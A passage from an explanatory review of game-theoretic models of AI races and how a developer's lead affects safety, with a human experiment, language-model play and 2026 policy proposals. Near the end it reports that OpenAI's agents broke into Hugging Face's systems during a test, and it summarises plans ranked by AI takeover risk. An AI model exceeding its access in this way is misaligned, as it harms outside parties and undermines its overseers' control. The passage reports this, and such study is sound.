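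This happens when ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a hopelessly distant laggard would keep doing research. If ordinary AI is worth less, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, as the usual argument for a big lead supposes, because either the laggard gives up on its own or the leader still finds it worthwhile to share to avoid the failures that the laggard's research would cause. If ordinary AI is worth too much, no gap prevents a race. AI already earns money at every step, so the case in which a distant laggard gives up on its own looks like the least realistic of these.

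In the one-shot contests described earlier, higher stakes only make both sides race harder, but here they can also make a deal easier by giving the leader a reason to share. If losing the race means a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, the leader in the example refuses to share at any gap, because it no longer fears losing enough to share in exchange for certainty.

The leader could offer money instead of sharing knowledge, but then the gap would grow while the laggard stood still. Once the gap was wide enough, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before that point, and a leader that expects this would stop paying earlier still. When discoveries come quickly, the deal therefore fails from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep to the deal.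 Money works better in some other cases, such as when discoveries are rare and the payments would last a long time.

Either side might cheat, but that doesn't always ruin the pact. A laggard that can do research in secret may still prefer not to when transformative AI is probably far off, or when failures are harmful or likely to expose it. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals. This arrangement may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

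Stafford and Trager's historical evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without them, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected until the text also promised them civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Some scholars deny that the United States meant the treaty as a trade. There is also evidence that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although signing the treaty made that less likely.

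An AI pact would be harder to define than a nuclear one. The nuclear powers already had the bomb and knew what they were withholding, but in the model nobody knows which discovery will be transformative until someone makes it. Inspectors can also count fuel rods and measure uranium enrichment. An AI pact would have to separate research that a laggard may do from research it must give up, although both use the same chips and many of the same methods.

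## Models in which the size of the lead sets the level of safety

In nearly all the contests described so far, contestants choose how much effort to make, and a leader that saves effort need not use it for safety. In a few models, each contestant instead has a fixed ability and chooses how much speed to give up for precautions, so a leader can trade its lead directly for safety.

### The gap divided by enmity

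Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which measures how well it would do with no precautions, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

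A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the laggard by a gap of Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions, the laggard can overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the laggard has to go just below *s* − Δ to overtake, and it then expects a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. So overtaking doesn't pay as long as

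*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. With a gap of 0.3, its safety level is 0.5 at an enmity of 0.6, and 0.3 at an enmity of 1. In the first case, the laggard's safety level is 0.2, and its expected payoff is 0.2 whether or not it overtakes.

The gap is on the same scale as the speed lost by being completely safe. If making an AI completely safe would delay it by ten months, a gap of 0.3 is a lead of three months. The leader would then need a six-month lead to be completely safe at an enmity of 0.6, and a ten-month lead at an enmity of 1.

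Halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this relationship to study a pledge by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge narrows the difference between winning and losing, so it works like lower enmity. If the enmity is 0.6, the winner gives away half its gains, and firms consider a donated gain 20% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls to 0.33. A leader with a gap of 0.3 then raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.9. For the pledge to work, the firms would have to trust a winner with immense power to keep its word.

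The model assumes that a leader will use its lead for safety. The leader cares only about winning and avoiding a disaster, so it spends any spare time on precautions. A real developer also earns money by releasing its product sooner. It is therefore better to read the formula as the most safety a leader can provide without letting its rival overtake it, which may be more than it chooses.

### Learning how large the gap is

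Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Neither team knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
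|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know any team's capability can't tell whether it is in a close race, where a small cut in safety would help it win. Teams that know only their own capability are dangerous when they are weak. With two teams, each sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1 + *e*, so a weak team takes few precautions, but it wins only if its rival is weaker still. When everything is public, close races are the danger. Doubling the range of capabilities cuts the chance that both teams are weak to about a quarter of what it was, but cuts the chance that they are close only to about half, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in the last row.

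In these examples the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck also matters. How much a higher score improves a state's odds depends on what they call decisiveness. A state that scores 0.1 more than its rival wins 73% of the time at a decisiveness of 10 and 62% at 5. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the gap divided by enmity.

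Luck affects safety most when the two states are equal. If both have a safety level of *s*, a small cut of *d* raises a state's chance of winning by *m* × *d*/4, where *m* is decisiveness. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, where *e* is enmity. The cut also lowers the state's expected payoff by *d*/2, because it wins half the time and is then less safe by *d*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is 2/(*m* × *e*), so equal states with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.2 when decisiveness is 10 and 0.4 when it is 5. Without luck they would take no precautions.

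The next table gives the chance of avoiding a disaster at an enmity of 1, for states that know the gap between them.

| Gap | No luck | Decisiveness 10 | Decisiveness 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 29% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 49% | 58% |

Luck makes close races much safer, but it does little for the safety of unequal races and can reduce it, because the less careful laggard sometimes wins. Luck also makes the size of the lead matter less. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.6 raises safety by 60 percentage points without luck, but by only 18 with luck at a decisiveness of 5.

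Telling rivals where they stand therefore makes unequal races safer but leads close rivals to cut safety sharply. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above 6. Close rivals become much more careful as luck matters more, whereas states that know only that they themselves are weak hardly change their behaviour at first.

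They suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more to build it quickly. If AI follows the same course, publicly reporting who is ahead would be more helpful early than near the end.

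Their historical examples of the effect of information come from the Cold War. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. But he didn't prove it, and the Americans, who believed they were behind, built faster. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik did prove that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and it also set off a race. These cases fit the model's predictions about who races, but they provide little evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

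### Losers that can still cause harm

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But contestants often run risky tests before anyone has won, and the loser's tests can go wrong too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also solved a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels, with a weight of up to one half on the loser's.

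The risk rises partly because the loser is usually the laggard, which takes fewer precautions. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.2. If both counted equally and neither changed its plans, the chance of avoiding a disaster would fall from 50% to 35%. With a gap of 0.6, the leader would be completely safe, but the laggard's level would be 0.4, leaving a 30% risk of disaster.

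Each state would also have less reason to take precautions, because it still gives up speed for them but gets only part of the benefit now that overall safety depends partly on its rival. When neither state knows anyone's capability and the loser's safety level counts as much as the winner's, each lowers its own by up to 30% at an enmity of 0.6, and by up to half at an enmity of 1. For states that know the gap, Emery-Xu and colleagues had to rely on simulations, in which the risk also rose steadily as the loser's safety level counted for more.

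### Laggards that deploy too early

A wider gap always makes the race safer in the formula that divides the gap by enmity, but not in Stafford and colleagues' model of early deployment. In their model, each state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3, where the technology is safe. A state at level 2 can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only one version, which is risky to use. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

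Suppose a laggard at level 1 expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys, it wins with a probability of 15%, causes a disaster with a probability of 10%, and otherwise nothing happens and it goes on to lose. Waiting costs it *e*, while deploying costs 0.1 + 0.75*e* on average, so it deploys if the enmity is above 0.4. More generally, it deploys if

enmity × the chance that deploying ends the race > the chance of disaster.

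Whether a laggard deploys depends on both its enmity and how close it is to the leader. If it is too far behind, its technology rarely works, so it has little to gain from deploying. If its version won only 2% of the time and still caused a disaster 10% of the time, it would deploy only at an enmity above 0.83.

If the hostile laggard in the example catches up to level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better, with perhaps a 2% chance of disaster instead of 10%, so keeping it just behind can be dangerous. A less hostile or weaker laggard deploys only after catching up, so the race is safer while the gap lasts. At very low enmity, neither state deploys until the technology is safe.

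A hostile laggard that might cause a disaster can also make the leader less careful, because it gives the leader a reason to deploy early and end the race first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader gives up only as much safety as it must to avoid being overtaken, and the laggard then does nothing dangerous.

Making the technology somewhat safer can also raise the overall risk. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, the enmity is 0.3 and a laggard's attempt ends the race half the time. Under the rule above, the laggard would deploy when the chance of disaster is below 15%. In the full model it deploys below about 17%, because waiting also exposes it to an accident caused by the leader. If research cut the chance of disaster from 18% to 16%, the laggard would start deploying and the overall risk would rise.

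*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence that people behave like this. The 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, they chose between a safe step forward and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as long, had a higher immediate payoff and added to their own risk of a setback. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out players' first-round choices. A lead did not make players less likely to choose the unsafe step if they had chosen it themselves in the previous round. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous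 round.

### When everyone takes the same risk

The model in Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* doesn't include a lead. Contestants choose only how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but if anyone goes beyond some unknown limit, everyone dies. Otherwise, the contestants compete for a prize under Tullock's rule, with the power of their technology in place of effort.

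In any equilibrium with fixed choices, all contestants choose the same restrictions, even if some care far more about winning than others. A contestant with stricter rules than the loosest one can relax them and improve its odds of winning without adding danger, because the risk depends only on the loosest rules. The contestant that values winning most decides how loose the rules become, because it has the most to gain by loosening them further.

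Suppose the risk grows in proportion to how loose the rules are, and a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. With two equally careful contestants and a Tullock power of 3, the chance of a catastrophe is 6.7%. If one of them values winning five times as much, the chance rises to 23%, and the careful contestant follows the reckless one in loosening its rules. With a power of 30, so that a slight advantage nearly decides the contest, even two equally careful contestants accept a 42% chance. These figures are for the safest equilibria, and everyone dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium too.

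Emery-Xu and colleagues find a milder version of the same effect. A state lowers its own safety level when it races against a rival that minds a disaster less, but the two states' safety levels need not end up equal. The researchers expect democracies to mind disasters more than autocracies do, so a democracy would be less careful against an autocracy than against another democracy.

Neither side has a lead in Polborn's model, so its result doesn't show that a lead is useless. Suppose one side's technology is strong enough to win 90% of the time under equal restrictions. Each side still gains by matching the other's looser rules, so the two still choose equal restrictions, and the leader is no more careful than the laggard. But loosening the restrictions now improves either side's odds of winning by less, so both are more careful, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 6.7% to 2.6%.

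The effect of a lead on safety therefore depends on whose system can cause the disaster. If only the winner's system can, a leader can use its lead to be safer than its rival. If the most dangerous system sets the risk for everyone, a leader that restricts itself more than its rival gives up some of its lead without making anyone safer. Current AI is closer to the second case, since several developers sell their systems at once and any of them can have an accident. The assumption that only the winner's system matters fits better if the first superhuman system would prevent others from being built.

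### More rivals and more resources

The models also differ on how the number of contestants affects risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows all capabilities, adding teams always increases the danger because the best two are likely to be closer together. With maximum capability and enmity both set to 1, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. In Polborn's example with a power of 3, the risk falls from 6.7% with two contestants to 4.5% with five. One contestant's extra boldness makes less difference against four rivals than against one, while its own death is just as bad however many others die with it. Polborn proves this result only for contestants who value winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe.

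In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, as long as adding labs doesn't change the industry's total risk at a given pace. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of risk, individual labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

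Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has room for both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. Firms then expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them just as much. Such a firm has little to protect by being careful, which is probably why it uses extra resources to race.

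Every firm has these resources, so the result isn't about one firm being ahead of another, but it does bear on proposals to limit computing power. A limit on every firm would reduce the risk in a crowded industry, but could increase it in an industry with only two or three firms, because they would do less safety work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for reducing the number of competitors and giving more support to those that remain. To do this, a government would need to know whether its industry had more or fewer firms than the critical number.

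## When a leader slows down and lets its rival catch up

In the static models above, developers choose their precautions once. A real developer can slow down, watch how its rival responds and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a race of this kind between two firms and ask when either would pace itself, that is, develop AI more slowly than it could so that safety work keeps up.

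At every moment, each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. While the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk grows with that firm's distance above the threshold. The laggard's capability adds no risk.

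A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's, so both firms gain if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so a firm slows down only to reduce the risk of the disaster, whereas contestants in the lottery contest and the all-pay auction slow down to save effort.

### Two cutoffs for the risk

Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1, the threshold moves at half of full speed, and both firms are exactly on it. If both race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both pace, moving at the threshold's speed, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 and there is no risk of disaster. Racing together adds 0.5 to the growth rate, so both firms prefer pacing together if the rate of disaster is higher than 0.5.

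If a firm slows to the threshold's speed while its rival races regardless, it gives up growth from its own capability, worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It will therefore slow down alone only if the rate of disaster is above 1.

The general cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Because the risk can rise as the firms pull away from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual risk does. They assume that firms respond only to current positions.

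| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower cutoff | Below 0.5 | Both firms always race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Always racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above the upper cutoff | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not |

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because racing gains a firm less when safe progress is nearly as fast. If the threshold moved at 0.6 of full speed, the cutoffs would be 0.4 and 0.8, so a constant hazard of 0.9 would no longer support a race. Patient firms are also more likely to pace if the risk rises with distance, because they care more about the later, more dangerous part of the race.

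### What slowing down costs the leader

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it draws level. The leader knows this, so it chooses between continuing to race and waiting for its rival. If it waits, it gives up its whole lead in return for both firms pacing once they are level.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle regime. The leader is on the threshold and the laggard is 0.1 units behind. If the leader races forever, it expects to earn as much as 0.3448 units of time at its present profit. If it paces, the laggard closes the gap in 0.2 units of time. When the leader's discount rate is 3, as in the example, pacing is worth

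1/3 + (*v* − 1/3) × e^(−6*G*),

where *G* is the gap and *v* is the value of the race once the firms are level. If both firms then pace, *v* is 0.4 and the leader's slowdown is worth 0.3699, which is better than racing. If the rival races on, the leader has to start racing again too, *v* is 0.3448, and the slowdown is worth only 0.3396. The leader has avoided risk for a short while but given up its lead for nothing.

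The 1/3 in the formula is the value to the leader of pacing forever against a rival that never draws level. Racing is worth more, so the leader loses by pacing until its rival catches up, and it can recover that loss only if both then pace. A larger gap delays the recovery. If the rival will pace once level, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader at a gap of 0.1, 0.353 at 0.2 and 0.344 at 0.3. When the gap exceeds about 0.29, the leader does better by racing forever.

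Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this. For a leader at a given distance above the threshold, widening the gap can change its best choice from pausing to racing but never from racing to pausing. This is the reverse of the usual argument for a large lead. The exception is that when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however far behind its rival is.

The result depends on how profits grow with capability. Each further unit of capability raises the leader's profit by the same percentage, however far ahead it is, so the model has no case in which a favourite has little left to win. In the earlier model in *Racing to Ruin*, firms could divide a fixed prize, and a firm that already had most of it would stop at a lower risk. It is unclear which assumption fits AI better. A developer that sells to a fixed number of customers is closer to the fixed-prize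 model, while one whose better models keep opening new markets is closer to the model with constant percentage gains.

A leader also cannot use its lead to improve safety here, because it does not control how fast the threshold moves. If it could use its spare time to speed up safety research, pausing would be worth more to it.

### Why a leader far above the threshold races on

A pause does not end the danger in this model, because existing systems stay risky until the threshold reaches them. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger came only from developing the technology further, so it ended when both firms stopped.

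The next table applies their formulas to two firms that are level, using the numbers above. The last two columns compare pacing only once the threshold is reached with racing forever, in the same units as before.

| Distance above the threshold | Chance of surviving the wait | Value of waiting | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 0.295 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.181 | 0.175 |
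| 0.8 | 2% | 0.130 | 0.133 |

Racing becomes the better choice at a distance of about 0.65. By then the firms would probably not survive to benefit from a safe future, so each prefers to earn what it can. A leader with a rival behind it also races from that point on, because slowing down would cost it the lead as well. If this is right, a leader has to slow down early, because if it waits too long it will no longer have a reason to.

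Some leaders do best to race a little further before they stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with linear risk and a faster threshold, a leader slightly above the threshold sprints briefly, pauses until its rival catches up, and then both wait for safety to arrive.

### When rivals cannot see each other's latest models

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by keeping each advance hidden for a fixed time, after which it becomes visible and starts to earn money and add risk. The firms start level, and each paces itself until it sees the other pull ahead, after which they race.

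A firm that breaks away gains a lead before its rival notices. If the delay is *L*, the lead is (1 − *g*) × *L*, and the rival can never win it back because neither firm can go faster than full speed. In the middle regime, joint pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, it survives delays of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only about 0.09. Joint pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives at any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every delay.

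Firms could shorten the detection delay by letting outsiders watch their internal work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But quicker detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for that confirmation. If the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

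### One lab's restraint against a common rule

Gan used the model described earlier, which separates the contest from the shared risk, to work out what happens if one of three labs slows down alone. The labs are equal, so this doesn't test restraint by a leader. When all three race, each puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%.

If one lab cuts that share to 0.06%, the level the three labs would choose together, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three followed the same rule, so one lab alone achieves 27% of the possible reduction. A smaller cut by that lab would not reduce the risk more.

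| Restrained lab's share of compute for capability research | Risk if one lab does this | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |

Most of the reduction in risk comes directly from the restrained lab. Each lab causes a third of the hazard, so the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had not reacted. Those two are still competing with each other. With the numbers Gan chose, a small cut by one lab would not slow them, and with a smaller prize it would make them speed up.

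A promise by all three labs would not hold without enforcement either. Each racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided jointly. Most of that difference comes from competition for the prize.

If only the most advanced system is dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, a leader that slows down could reduce the danger more than a contestant that is level with its rivals. The benefit then lasts until a rival catches up.

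### How long a paused leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between two countries and estimates how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader's discoveries. As the gap closes, it has less left to copy, so the leader can pause for 12 months before the follower draws level. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds.

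The estimate depends heavily on the follower's resources. With as much compute as the leader, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. If the leader slows down just enough to keep its lead, the follower could still close the same gap faster later on, because its compute keeps growing. Even if both countries pause, the time the follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years.

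Restraint by the leader alone can raise the risk for the world. In Gan's model, if the follower races, a cap on the monthly risk the leader may take lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the two countries' combined chance. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end, so the follower can catch up when both have very capable systems, and in the model both countries' systems are dangerous. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan does not present its numbers as estimates of real countries' abilities.

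### How people behave when they are ahead

Theory leaves open whether a lead makes people more careful. The one direct test is the experiment described earlier, in which 338 people chose between safe steps and longer, unsafe ones. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran it online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Each participant played a company racing against another, and neither player saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

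In every round, each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the rival 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback, whatever they had chosen.

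Two planned hypotheses failed. The first was that players would be more careful under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum. The second was that their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice among gambles, would predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

Fernández Domingos and Han estimated only afterwards how the odds of an unsafe choice changed with each extra step of lead, depending on what both players had done in the previous round. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

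| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice per step of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −7% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

The first row and the fall of about a quarter mentioned earlier come from an estimate of −0.296 in log odds (standard error 0.149). Leaving out players' first-round choices changes the estimate to −0.238 (standard error 0.150). The difference between players who had just chosen safe and those who had just chosen unsafe is clearer, at 0.466 with first-round choices included and 0.448 without them.

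When the analysis does not separate players by their last choices, each step of lead is associated with about 11% higher odds of an unsafe choice, though the increase is not clearly different from zero. Unsafe steps are longer, so the players in front had often taken more of them. The experiment cannot show whether being ahead changed anyone's behaviour, because it did not assign leads at random.

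Its risks also differ from those of an AI catastrophe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player in front had the most to lose from an unsafe choice, and a player far behind had nothing to lose by taking risks. If a disaster would hurt everyone, the player behind also has a reason to be careful, so the two should differ less in how careful they are.

### The same game played by language models

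Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check. The team first repeated the analysis of the human data and got almost the same estimates, including −0.295 for being ahead after two safe choices. This confirms the calculation, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with new participants.

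Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. Each model played much the same way from game to game, whereas people's play covered nearly the whole range. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its games followed different patterns.

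Pham and colleagues studied how position affected play in races among three to five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was in front or tied for first, and 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84% and 87%, so position hardly mattered. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as keen on risk, the order reversed, with 63% for leaders and 50% for those in last place. They suspect that unsafe play puts a player in front in the first place, a problem that also affects the human data.

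Some models may also fail to keep track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and updated it correctly after a move 22% of the time. A player that loses track of who is ahead can't respond sensibly to a lead. Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for the seven models whose play they compared with people's, so we don't know how far this explains those models' choices.

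## What AI developers and countries do with a lead

In 2026 the two leading American AI companies each held back some of their work and publicly explained why. These cases are the closest thing to a real-world test of whether a large lead makes a developer careful.

### Counting a lead in months

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranked five plans for avoiding an AI takeover according to how much political will they need and how much time they leave for safety work.

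| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody, but a small team in the company works on safety | Little or none |
| E | Nobody, and hardly anyone works on safety | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, and advised people to work mainly towards Plans C and D. These are one researcher's judgements, and we can't use them to work out how much a month of lead reduces the risk, because the plans with more time also assume more people who care about safety.

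*2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that a national lead could provide time for safety. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to harm safety because companies would release models faster with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

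Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Amodei wants AI companies to let in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger without the United States losing its lead.

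For a lead to make AI safer, it has to be a lead over the nearest rival. The leader must know that it has one, keep others from stealing it, and want extra safety more than extra profit or a longer lead. The extra time must also do some good.

### From computing power to research speed

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has time to spare. He suggests that laboratories could pace themselves by capping the compute they use for frontier research while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack thinks the real American advantage is a ratio of about 9 to 1 in compute, rather than the few months by which American models lead.

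No single laboratory has all of that compute. Parrack puts one leading American laboratory's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart, and estimates that its research goes about 1.9 times as fast when the two laboratories' models are equally capable. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. The estimate is close to the square root of the compute ratio (√3.5 ≈ 1.87). The table assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, and counts the lead in months of Chinese progress.

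| American laboratory's research compute, as a multiple of its Chinese rival's | Share of its compute | Speed relative to the rival | Change in lead over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% | 1.9 | +10 months |
| 2 | 57% | 1.4 | +5 months |
| 1 | 29% | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.7 | −3.5 months |

The laboratory could keep its lead with 29% of its compute and put the rest into safety and security. Parrack also suggests using twice as much compute as China does, which would leave 43% for other work and still widen the lead.

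Countries can also use compute left over from research to run AI in their economies and armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China. This figure assumes a single American programme. If four American laboratories each matched the whole Chinese research effort, the ratio would be 14.

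The speed advantage is more fragile. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies can't. If two equal Chinese laboratories pooled theirs, the compute ratio would fall from 3.5 to 1.75 and the speed advantage from 1.9 to 1.3. Followers also copy leaders, as in Gan's model of two countries, so a leader with only as much compute as its rival would probably lose ground.

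### A country's lead and a company's lead

Amodei writes in a second essay that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader's safety level is at most its gap divided by the enmity. Suppose complete safety would delay the leader by ten months, an American rival is two months behind (a gap of 0.2) and a Chinese rival is nine months behind (a gap of 0.9). Suppose also that the enmity is 0.5 between the two American companies and 1 between the leader and the Chinese company. The American rival gains by overtaking if the leader's safety level is above 0.4, and the Chinese rival only if it is above 0.9. So the leader has to stay at 0.4, even if it doubles its lead over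 the Chinese rival.

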